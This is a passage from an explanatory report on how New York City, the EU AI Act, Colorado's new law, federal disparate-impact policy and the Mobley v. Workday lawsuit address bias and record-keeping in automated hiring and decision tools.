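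The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement from the responsible agency, which has a new commissioner, more staff and more money. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study could collect the data on applicants, job offers and hires that the annual audits leave out.

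### Europe's rules on feedback and monitoring

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws to address feedback loops by name. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any loops that remain. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it.

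Hiring, credit and access to public services are among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72 is in a separate chapter from those rules, and most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the monitoring is meant to check whether systems meet the high-risk requirements, so it will have little practical effect until those requirements apply.

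Neither article prescribes a fairness measure. Official technical standards could specify one, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one relevant standard, on quality management for AI providers, and the others were still in development.

Article 15 may also miss some of the feedback loops researchers have found. A screener may not count as one that "continues to learn" if it stays fixed for a year before the vendor replaces it with a retrained version. It is also unclear whether the rule covers an agent whose notes change while its underlying model stays the same. Rejected applicants who stop applying also change the system's later inputs, but the provider would have to follow people outside the system to notice this.

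The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is long enough to reconstruct a selection rate, but too short to compare a nurse's score with a year of performance. The Act as passed in 2024 also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions.

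### Colorado's explanations and federal policy

Colorado has moved away from requiring companies to assess their systems for discrimination. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to manage risk and conduct impact assessments (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*). A federal court blocked enforcement of that law in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced it in May before it took effect.

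The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other important services. Organisations must tell people that they use an automated system. If the system materially influences a decision against someone, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then request a human review, which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the original evidence and must not simply default to the system's output.

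These are rights for individuals, and an explanation given to one person cannot reveal a gap between groups. The duties on explanations and records do not require organisations to calculate selection rates. Organisations must keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance, which may include the system's version and a list of changes. These records would help an investigator link a change in outcomes to a new model, but only if the organisation also kept the scores and knew the applicants' groups.

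The law also exempts tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. A tool that understated women's health problems, like one model in Rickman's study of care records, could influence who gets care and still be exempt if it gave no score or recommendation.

Enforcement is also limited. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill allows 60 days to fix problems before the state acts and creates no new right for individuals to sue. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the state's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and objects that this is too vague for businesses to rely on. That focus could also miss the disparities that are hardest to find, because a company that never measures its outcomes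 is unlikely to be causing disparities intentionally.

Federal policy gives companies less reason to look for disparities between groups. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a group, even if nobody intended it to. Impact ratios are one way to identify such cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing the doctrine. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing it contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

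Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a memo cannot repeal it, so applicants can still bring their own claims. But an applicant usually sees only their own rejection, while a federal agency can demand records about everyone who applied. Without such investigations, measurement depends more on what courts order companies to disclose. Mills also describes a suit against the vendor Eightfold AI over whether its applicant scores are consumer reports, like credit reports. If they are, applicants could gain a right to see and dispute them.

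### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known case about access to these records began in 2023, when Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleged that Workday's hiring software discriminated against him (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a collective age discrimination claim to proceed. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

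More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider claims that could cover millions of applicants. To qualify for the age claim, a person must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. Applicants can hardly prove that it did, because the evidence is in the logs of Workday and its customers.

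Workday also argues that the three features in dispute have too little in common to be handled in a single case. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

This dispute is partly about measurement. Pooling different jobs can hide serious gaps, which is a reason to analyse each feature and position separately. But splitting the case into thousands of small ones would leave many with too few applicants to detect a gap, and would hide how often the same person was rejected across employers. An expert with access to the full logs could analyse each position first and then follow individuals across employers.

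The logs would need to show which features were active for each job, each applicant's score or rank, whether a recruiter saw it and what happened next. They would also need applicants' ages, or a reliable way to infer them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 9 March 2027 the court will hear Workday's request to break up the group bringing age-bias claims. If the judge grants it, the group's 15,000 members would have to pursue their claims individually.
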